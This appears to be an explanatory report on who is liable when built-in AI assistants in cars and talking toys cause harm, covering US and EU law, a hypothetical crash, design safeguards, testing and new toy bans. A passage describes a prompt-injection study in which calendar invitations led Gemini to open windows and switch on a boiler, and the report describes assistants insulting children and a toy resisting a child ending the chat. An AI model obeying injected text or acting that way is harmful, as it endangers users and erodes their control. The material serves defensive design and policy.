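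In any of these cases, the plaintiffs would have to find out what went wrong inside the system. The National Law Review quotes a 2025 essay in which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, admits that developers can't explain precisely why a generative AI system picks one word over another. This makes it hard for a family to identify a faulty design and prove that a different one would have prevented the harm. A bad system prompt is easier to trace, as xAI's tests of Grok's instructions showed in July 2025. A court could ask an expert to repeat such tests.

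California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI tool.

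The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a sharp criticism of this reasoning. The Supreme Court protects video games partly because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and chatbots use both. Barrett was also writing only for herself. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warned that without protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. Conway declined to send the question to an appeals court early, and the case settled before any higher court considered it.

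In car cases, the speech defence would be stronger when the claim depends on what the assistant said. If an assistant suddenly shouts nonsense at full volume, a passenger can sue over the noise, whatever the words mean. If the driver turned round because the assistant had insulted a child, the claim depends on the content, but also on the timing and setting. A court could order the company to pay for a broken leg without banning those words in general.

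Section 230, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why a social network usually isn't liable for a user's post. This defence fits a chatbot poorly because the chatbot composes its own replies, even if it learned to write from other people's text. It would fit better if Grok read out a stranger's post from X word for word. The *Garcia* order doesn't discuss Section 230, but the National Law Review expects AI companies to try the defence in later cases. Plaintiffs can respond by suing over design features instead of content.

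Two defamation cases show how much a company's warnings might matter. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact because of the company's disclaimers. It also counted OpenAI's work to reduce such errors in the company's favour. But in July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck at an early stage, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

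A disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes helps keep people from believing false answers. It would do little for a driver whose assistant starts verbally abusing a child in the car, because it wouldn't stop her from turning round and taking her eyes off the road. The passenger may never have seen the disclaimer, and a five-year-old with a talking bear can't read it.

Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It has not become law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties,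 which might include a passenger who never agreed to use the chatbot. Until Congress acts, liability depends mostly on each state's law.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a supplier's computers, and whether the customer buys it or subscribes to it. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument that it provides a service would therefore help it much less in Europe.

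A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls its integration or supply. One of the directive's examples is a voice assistant for controlling other products. A car assistant that adjusts the climate control on request fits this description well. A toy bear's chatbot probably fits too, since the bear can't talk without it.

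But the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so the law still distinguishes a device from the ideas it conveys. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A car maker could argue that an insult from its assistant is also information. The passenger would answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the assistant's software produces the insult itself. European courts have not yet decided between these arguments for a chatbot.

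According to the European Parliament's summary in *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the product's intended users, so a chatbot in a toy bear for three-year-olds has to be safer than one for adults. It must also consider how the product may change after sale by learning or gaining features.

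For built-in assistants, the new directive's most important change is that makers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. That defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the maker's control, including any that it allows another company to supply. A car maker that lets its supplier switch the chatbot's underlying model after the sale is therefore responsible for any defect the switch causes.

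The maker is also liable if it fails to provide an update the product needs to stay safe. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to provide updates, and a maker isn't responsible if an owner refuses to install one. But a company that knows its toy bear has become dangerous and leaves it running can't avoid liability on the grounds that the bear was safe when it was sold.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damaged property and destroyed personal data. The preamble describes psychological damage as certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Each country decides how much, if anything, to award for pain and suffering.

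The new rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition of a product. Once an injured person shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as a transcript, the system prompt and the dates of model changes. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

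The court makes the same presumption if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. In a technically complex case, it can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a transcript showing that the assistant was giving directions at the time.

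The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 rules will still apply to most cars on European roads for years. An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it counts as a substantial modification. Where product-safety rules don't set the threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and either create a new hazard or increase the risk. According to the preamble, the modified product enters the market again on the date of the change.

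A model replacement that makes an assistant slightly ruder would probably not qualify. An update that first puts a free-talking chatbot into a 2022 car is much more likely to, though the car maker would reply that it had always expected to add entertainment features. The model supplier might face a separate argument that its new model is itself a product, which it put on the market in 2027, even though the car is older.

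Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, so no country had missed the deadline in the first days of December. If a country is late, a person injured there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. Judges would interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and the injured person might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

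Some politicians want EU liability law to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and not innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act. For a car or a toy, the directive on defective products already provides much of what van Sparrentak wants. A separate law could still matter for kinds of harm that the directive doesn't cover.

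### An invented crash

Suppose Dana buys a new car in 2027. One night, the company that supplies the car's assistant replaces the model on its own servers. The next afternoon, Dana's ten-year-old nephew Leo asks for a joke from the back seat, and the assistant calls him worthless and keeps insulting him. Dana turns round to see whether he is crying. The car is moving at 50 km/h and travels about 28 metres in the two seconds before she looks ahead. It hits a stationary van, and Leo's leg is badly injured.

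Dana is the easiest person to sue. She had a duty to watch the road, and she could have told Leo to ignore the voice until she found somewhere to stop. Her lawyer would argue she reacted as any adult might to a sudden shock. In the European Union, compulsory car insurance covers injuries to passengers, so Leo's family would probably claim from the insurer first. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the companies. Insurers may bring some of the first cases about built-in assistants because they have lawyers, crash data and a reason to establish who pays.

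The car maker would face a design claim in the United States. Leo's lawyers would argue that the car was defective because it had no quick way to silence the assistant and because the maker had connected a family car to whatever model its supplier considered newest, rather than because of the insult itself. This argument would also help with timing, since American courts judge a product mainly by its condition when it left the maker. The connection that allowed an untested replacement was already in the car when Dana bought it, although the abusive model didn't yet exist.

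Leo would then have to prove that the defect caused the crash. He can probably show that Dana would have kept her eyes on the road if the assistant had told a joke. Her decision to turn round is a harder issue, because it could break the legal connection. It usually wouldn't if her reaction was foreseeable, and car makers know that children distract drivers. They also know that chatbots can change suddenly, since Grok did so in public in 2025.

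The facts could easily be less favourable to Leo. If Dana had chosen an insulting persona with an 18+ label, the assistant would have done roughly what she asked, and a jury might blame her for using it with a child in the car. If the car had stored no transcript, the case might depend on the memories of a frightened driver and a ten-year-old.

The model supplier made the change, so Leo has a good argument that the supplier was careless if it didn't test the new model for use in cars. He could also sue the supplier as a component maker, as Garcia sued Google. The supplier would reply that it sells a general-purpose model and that the car maker wrote the system prompt and chose the filters. That defense would be more convincing if the same model had behaved well in every other product that night.

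Under the European directive, Leo could hold both companies liable without proving that either was careless. The car maker allowed the supplier to change the model, so the change falls within the car maker's control. The supplier is liable if its component made the car defective, but it has a defence if the fault came from the car's design or the car maker's instructions. An order to disclose the prompt and the model's test results would help the court decide.

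The two systems could also divide the payment differently. Suppose Leo's losses are 200,000 dollars or euros, and a court finds Dana 50% responsible, the car maker 30% and the supplier 20%. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only their own share. Under the European directive, Leo can demand the whole amount from either company, and Dana's mistake doesn't reduce what the companies owe him.

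| Defendant | Share of blame | Most Leo could collect from it in Florida | Most he could collect from it under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | $100,000 | Depends on national traffic law |
| Car maker | 30% | $60,000 | €200,000 |
| Model supplier | 20% | $40,000 | €200,000 |

Leo can't collect more than 200,000 in total under either system. The difference matters if one defendant can't pay, as a small toy company might not. In Florida, if Dana had no money or insurance, Leo would lose half of his compensation.

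Dana's mistake can reduce what she receives for her own injuries. In Florida, she would be compensated for half of her losses if the jury found her 50% responsible, but generally would get nothing if it found her 51% responsible.

Contracts affect Leo less than they affect the companies. Dana may have accepted terms that require arbitration or limit the car maker's liability, but Leo agreed to nothing. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce limits on a maker's liability for injuries from consumer products, and the European directive forbids such limits for the damage it covers. The contract between the car maker and the supplier mainly determines which company bears the cost after Leo is paid. A large supplier may insist that the device maker test every model and pay for any claims. European law lets very small software firms negotiate similar protection, according to the *EU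 Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, so a device maker could have to pay for a small supplier's mistake.

### If the child is only upset

Now suppose Dana keeps her eyes on the road and nobody crashes, but Leo cries, sleeps badly for a week and refuses to get into the car. This is closer to what Farah Nasser described in Toronto, and is probably more common than a crash.

In the United States, Leo would probably get nothing. Strict liability mainly covers physical harm to people and property, and many states limit negligence claims for distress alone. Florida usually requires a physical impact or a physical sign of the distress. A faulty model change would rarely qualify as intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that was deliberate or reckless. If the car maker had advertised the assistant as safe for children, Leo's parents or the state might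 have a claim for misleading advertising.

In Europe, Leo may have a claim under the directive if a doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder that needs treatment. A week of distress probably doesn't qualify, however cruel the assistant was. Even with a diagnosis, his family would have to show that one conversation caused the disorder, and the company would look for other causes, such as bullying at school. The presumptions could help, but the court would still need some evidence that the conversation was a likely cause.

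A chatbot in a toy bear could upset 20,000 children in one night without giving any of them a claim large enough to pay for a lawyer. A group action might combine the claims, but only if they are valid. For this kind of harm, regulators are more likely than private lawsuits to make a company change its product.

### Should companies be strictly liable?

One argument for strict liability is that the device maker and the supplier control the chatbot. They choose the model, decide when to change it and hold the transcripts, while an injured passenger may not even know which company's chatbot the car uses. To prove negligence, she would have to show what careful engineers would have done with a system whose behavior its developers can't fully explain. The companies can also insure themselves and spread the cost over every car they sell.

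American judges sometimes treat a precaution as necessary if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose $15,000 of testing before a model change lowers the chance of a serious crash from 2% to 1%, and the crash would cost $5 million. The testing reduces the expected loss by $50,000, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is negligent under this test. Strict liability also affects which features a company offers.

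After the test, a 1% chance of a crash remains, with an expected cost of another $50,000. The victims bear that cost under a negligence rule, because the company took reasonable care, but the company bears it under strict liability. If the risk comes from an argumentative persona that earns only $30,000, a strictly liable company has a reason to drop it, while a company liable only for negligence would test it and keep it.

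Opponents fear that companies would drop useful things too. A voice assistant that replaces a touchscreen may prevent crashes, but its maker pays for the assistant's failures without receiving the full benefit of the crashes it prevents. Small toy companies might not find affordable insurance. Law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he thinks it equally possible that early victories such as Garcia's will offer false hope.

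Liability could also restrict speech. FIRE argues that unpredictable lawsuits would push developers to remove ideas that somebody dislikes. A company that had to pay whenever a chatbot upset a listener would probably make it refuse to discuss religion, war or death. Some parents would welcome that in a toy, but an adult driver might reasonably want to discuss those subjects.

These objections are much weaker for physical injuries than for distress. A broken leg is easy to verify, and chatbots cause few of them, so companies held liable for such injuries wouldn't face a claim from everyone who dislikes an answer. Strict liability therefore makes most sense when an assistant does something its user did not choose and somebody gets physically hurt. For distress without a diagnosis, a negligence rule or a regulator's fine seems better, because either can punish a company that ignored a known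 fault without making it liable for every unpleasant answer.

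## What can makers and lawmakers do before sale?

An over-the-air update can change a toy bear's instructions but can't add a physical off switch, so device makers have to decide before sale which buttons a product has, what its chatbot can operate, and whether the product still works without the chatbot. Hardly anyone has measured how well such safeguards work in real products, so the evidence for them comes mostly from the failures of products that lacked them.

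### Design choices and their costs

The surest way to keep a toy off a subject is to write all its lines in advance. Mattel did this for Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll it released in 2015. *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the doll sent a child's words to a server, which picked the best reply from thousands of scripted lines. This meant the doll couldn't improvise an obscene reply, though its answers could be dull. It left the market over privacy concerns, which scripting didn't solve because the doll could store what a child said and bring it up weeks later.

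A toy bear that talks freely needs another kind of limit. A separate program can check each reply against a short list of permitted subjects and replace any reply that strays from it. This would probably have stopped the Kumma bear from explaining how to tie knots and light matches. The filter also slows the conversation and will sometimes block a reply that a child needs. For example, the bear may change the subject when a four-year-old says that her grandmother has died.

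If a product has only one fixed persona, a child can't pick a crude character from a menu, as a boy in Toronto may have done. Testing is also much cheaper. Suppose a car maker offers ten personas in five languages and wants 3,000 ten-minute test conversations for each combination. At xAI's launch price of five cents a minute, those 150,000 conversations would cost $75,000 every time the model changed, not including the cost of judging the replies. Testing one persona would cost $7,500. The maker would lose a selling point, though, because some adults enjoy the other characters. It could keep them behind a code on the owner's phone.

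Many owners never open a settings menu, so the default matters more than the options. In the Toronto car, the adult setting and children's mode were both off, which left a 12-year-old talking to a chatbot meant for older users. If child-safe settings were the default, an adult who didn't want them could turn them off in a minute. The children's mode also has to work, and Common Sense Media found that Grok's often didn't.

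A limit on conversation length targets failures like Kumma's, which appeared as a chat went on, but the right limit is hard to choose. California will soon require a default limit of one hour per session for children. That would have interrupted few of the long conversations in PIRG's 2025 tests, which lasted between ten minutes and an hour. A toy maker could end each conversation when the story ends, perhaps after 15 minutes, and start the next one fresh, but the bear would then forget details such as the dragon's name. A reset also does little about drift triggered by a single upsetting message.

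A car's software can already detect hard braking, an indicator or a motorway slip road, and the maker could use these signals to pause the assistant or shorten its replies. This would keep the assistant from insulting the driver or giving a long answer during a merge. The car would still have to give directions and safety warnings. Nobody knows how much this would help, because studies disagree about whether passengers who pause in the same way make driving safer. The United States also has no guidelines on when a voice assistant should be quiet.

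Makers can fit a physical switch that disconnects the microphone and loudspeaker, which works even if the software fails completely. The switch also lets a child play with a toy while its microphone is off. In a car, it is best placed on the steering wheel, where the driver can find it by touch. The switch is cheap, but it can't prevent the first bad remark, and a three-year-old may not know when to use it.

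Makers can keep simple commands that work without the chatbot, so that they can shut down a misbehaving assistant in an emergency without disabling basic functions. A driver could still clear the windscreen or call home with a button or a set phrase, and a toy bear could still play a few recorded stories. But the maker has to maintain two systems, and the backup will seem like a waste of money as long as the chatbot works.

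### What the assistant can operate

An assistant that only talks can offend, mislead or distract, but any further harm requires a person to act on its words. One that can control locks and heating, make purchases or send email can act on a mistake by itself. If an assistant misunderstands one command in a hundred and a driver gives it ten a day, it will do the wrong thing about three times a month. If it controls only the radio, it will play the wrong song, but if it can use her bank card and email account, it may make a payment she didn't intend or send her boss a message meant for her sister.

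Outsiders can also exploit an assistant's control over devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and carried out the instructions. In demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts, it opened the windows of a flat and switched on the boiler. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, and cannot reliably tell commands from material it should only read.

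Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, some of them through emails and shared documents, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although one of the demonstrated attacks opened a window. Google says it responded with several layers of defence, including more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that looks for injected instructions. The researchers estimate that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

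Limiting what an assistant can do without a person's agreement helps against both these attacks and unstable personas, although none of the attacks depends on an unstable persona. The researchers' scale of harm is a useful start. It rates turning on a boiler as moderate, opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in, and hijacking a moving car as critical. A car maker could similarly sort an assistant's functions into permission tiers by how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it.

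| Tier | Examples in a car | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only | Answering a question, telling a story | Nothing |
| Easily undone | Changing the music, adjusting the temperature by a few degrees | Nothing, but the assistant says what it did |
| Affects the journey or other people | Changing the destination, making a call, sending an email | The assistant reads out the details and the driver presses a button on the wheel |
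| Hard to undo | Buying something, unlocking the doors | The owner enters a code while the car is parked |
| Never | Steering, braking, releasing the child locks | The assistant has no such function |

These tiers would allow less than current products do. The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) lists coffee and DoorDash meals among the things subscribers can order by voice on the road. Under the table's rules, subscribers would have to park first, unless the owner had approved a small spending limit in advance. This would annoy people who bought the feature to save time.

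Software outside the model has to enforce the tiers, because a system prompt that forbids unlocking the doors may fail when the persona does. If the model tries to unlock the doors at 100 km/h, an ordinary program in the car should reject the request, whatever the conversation was about. The confirmation also has to take a form that the chatbot can't imitate and a passenger can't easily supply, since a spoken "yes" might come from a child in the back seat or from the radio.

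Each confirmation request takes some of the driver's attention, and people who get too many start approving them without listening. That is a good reason not to require confirmation for small actions such as changing the music. But once the assistant has read an email or an invitation, a stranger's text is part of the conversation, and the car could require a button press even for small actions until a new conversation starts.

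### A test for persona failures

Testers of talking toys need to use the finished product, with its own microphone, system prompt and filter, in a room with a television on. Typed questions can't expose mishearings like Miko 3's.

The tests also need children's voices. The maker could record children of several ages and accents, with their parents' consent, and include mumbling and interruptions by younger siblings. Synthetic voices are cheaper but probably too clear. For a car, the recordings should include road noise and passengers talking over the driver.

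Some test conversations should run for as long as the product allows. Testers can ask the same awkward question in the second minute and again in the fiftieth to see whether the safeguards weaken. Many conversations should be emotional, because the drift experiments found that personas shifted most in those. A tester might tell the bear about a dead hamster or a bully at school, and tell the car about a divorce. The testers then repeat these tests for every selectable persona and every language.

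The maker should write down what counts as a serious failure before testing begins, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever it finds. An AI judge can score all the replies, but people should read every reply it flags and a random sample of those it passes, because AI judges differ in how they score personas.

The maker reruns the whole test on each new version of the model and keeps the product on the old version until the new one passes. This is possible only if the supplier offers fixed versions and gives enough notice before withdrawing one. A device maker should get both in the contract, because it will have little bargaining power once it has sold products that depend on the model.

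A test with no failures can't rule out rare ones. A maker that sees no failures in 3,000 conversations can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of conversations and also applies to retesting after an update. If 100,000 children each talk to their toy bear once a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 bad conversations a day.

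Dividing the test among several personas weakens the limit for each one. If the 3,000 conversations cover ten personas equally, each gets 300, and its limit rises to 1 in 100. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the overall limit to about 1 in 630.

Testing is much better at finding faults than at proving a product safe. A fault that appears in 1 conversation in 50 has a 95% chance of turning up within about 150 conversations, or 25 hours of testing at ten minutes each. A small team at PIRG found the faults in Kumma, a $99 toy bear, and its maker, FoloToy, could have found them first.

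### California's two laws and New York's ban

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one law that pauses the sale of chatbot toys and another that sets standards for chatbots children use. The first, Senate Bill 867, forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", to hold one for sale, or to offer one to a retailer. The text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy as *SB 867* (2026), doesn't give a starting date, so the pause begins on 1 January 2027 under California's general rule for new laws. It expires on 1 January 2031.

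The law counts a physical product as a toy if someone designed, made or marketed it for children under 16 to play with. An earlier version set the age at 18 and considered only what the manufacturer designed or intended. Adding marketing could matter a great deal, because many Amazon listings gave an age range of 16 to 18. A seller that promotes a bear for three-year-olds would now struggle to rely on that age range.

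A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike replies and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Kumma clearly fits this definition. A plastic dinosaur that answers questions about fossils and remembers nothing might not, and some maker will presumably try to avoid the law by selling a toy like that. The law exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice speakers that neither build a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

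Cars and refrigerators aren't toys, so the pause doesn't affect them. It also doesn't require anyone to switch off a bear a child already owns. But it seems to stop a parent from selling that bear second-hand, because the ban applies to every "person" and makes no exception for used toys.

California relies on private lawsuits to enforce the pause. Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family whose illegal toy has caused no problems might find it hard to show an injury. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law. The final text does not include that condition.

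New York chose a longer ban with heavier penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on 24 November, with fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). *New York's chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026) reports that it takes effect 90 days after the signing, in late February 2027, so it won't affect this year's Christmas presents.

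California's second law, Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots in general. Starting on 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose family sued OpenAI after his death, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

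A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Replacing the model behind an assistant would often qualify, even if nobody installed anything on the device. This definition therefore covers server-side changes that the UN's rules on vehicle software probably don't cover.

For a child's account, the default settings must turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies also have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have emotions, or discouraging breaks. When PIRG's researchers tried to end a conversation with Miko 3 in 2025, it protested, which comes close to discouraging breaks. Independent auditors will check compliance, but the law sets no maximum failure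 rate and lets companies choose most of their own tests.

Whether Adam's Law applies to a car may depend on the assistant's persona. An assistant that gives directions is probably not a companion, but Grok's "Romantic" mode looks very much like one. The law lets a company determine the user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A car usually has one account and several passengers, so only the second option would reliably protect a 12-year-old in the back seat.

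At least ten states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar technology in the first five months of 2026, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). The laws differ in ways that affect how makers program toys. Washington's requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI, while Oregon's requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, according to The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026). Congress also has a bill on AI toys, but a Maryland bill to regulate them failed, as Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports.

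### Sale rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines on these bans give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. The bans probably don't cover a toy bear that starts discussing adult subjects, because they concern systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

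Most talking toys may not count as high-risk either. The category includes AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a regulated product, but only if an outside body must assess the product. Toy makers can often certify their own toys against published standards. For toys that do qualify as high-risk, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Cars follow separate approval rules, and the Act's high-risk requirements will apply to them only through future vehicle legislation.

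The EU's new toy safety regulation deals more directly with what a toy says, because it will require makers of connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health. It applies from 1 August 2030. Until then, a 2009 directive written with choking, chemicals and fire in mind remains in force. California's pause ends five months after the new regulation begins to apply, so its lawmakers will have little European experience to learn from.

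China has rules on how humanlike AI services interact with users. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, a description that fits a talking toy bear better than a navigation assistant. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a service offered emotional companionship to a minor. It also called for a security assessment when a company launched such a service or made major changes to it.

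Chinese car makers also face a mandatory national standard on software updates, in force for new vehicle types since January 2026. In February 2025 the government told them to test updates thoroughly and file them with the industry ministry before sending them out. Like the UN's rules, these requirements concern software that a company sends to the car, so a new AI model on a supplier's server could fall outside them.

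### Ban, standards or voluntary guidelines?

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, presents the pause as a way to gain time for toy law, which he argues deals well with toxic paint and choking but needs to catch up with toys that talk (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). Only one member of the Assembly voted against the pause. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it because young children may become emotionally dependent on a machine that imitates friendship. In New York, the ban's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the toys to Talky Tina, the sinister doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026).

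The rule of three is a better argument than Talky Tina for banning toys that hold free conversations. A small company can't afford enough tests to show that its bear goes wrong less than once in 100,000 conversations, and a three-year-old can't report a failure. A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can usually tell within a minute whether a toy holds a free conversation, without running 3,000 tests.

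A ban treats all makers alike, including those that have spent money on safety. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations when PIRG retested it in 2026, and PIRG praised Miko's guardrails, yet California will bar both until 2031 if they count as companions. Children may also turn to a chatbot on a parent's tablet that nobody designed for children.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the pause only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when it ends. Adam's Law weakens that objection because it covers companion chatbots in any product, so toys that return to shops in 2031 will presumably have to comply with it. The foundation also feared that the version of the bill covering everyone under 18 would apply to tutoring tools. Lawmakers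 lowered the age to 16 and limited the law to physical products, but a robot that teaches fractions through games could still count as a toy.

Business groups' main concern was uncertainty. The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, argued that a vague definition of a toy would invite lawsuits against companies trying to comply. The toy industry has mainly responded by offering its own rules. The Toy Association said in March 2026 that it was working with its members and outside lawyers on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines". An industry can revise its guidelines within weeks of a new kind of failure, whereas the EU's toy regulation, adopted in 2025, won't apply until 2030.

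Voluntary rules work best on companies with a reputation to lose, such as Mattel. Many of the worst results came from brands that few parents had heard of, and one of them, Alilo, failed PIRG's tests two years in a row despite the publicity. Consumer advocates who want more state bans similarly argue in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) that companies can't be trusted to decide whether children's toys are safe. Amazon's new approval requirement puts some pressure on small brands, but Amazon introduced it only after researchers and journalists had tested the toys.

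Mandatory standards cover those companies and still reward the ones that improve. Their weakness is that someone has to define what counts as passing. Adam's Law requires an assessment and an audit, but a company could satisfy both by testing with easy questions. A stricter rule might require makers to publish how many conversations they tested, in which voices and personas, and how many went wrong. Buyers could then distinguish a toy bear that had no failures in 3,000 conversations from one that had none in 30.

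Halting sales seems easier to justify for toys than for cars. A four-year pause on talking bears would do families fairly little harm, since children have plenty of other toys and can still play with a bear that doesn't talk. Banning assistants from cars would send drivers back to the touchscreen for many tasks, which is probably more dangerous than an ordinary conversation. For cars, it would be more sensible to require permission tiers, a button on the steering wheel that silences the assistant, and a new test whenever the model changes.
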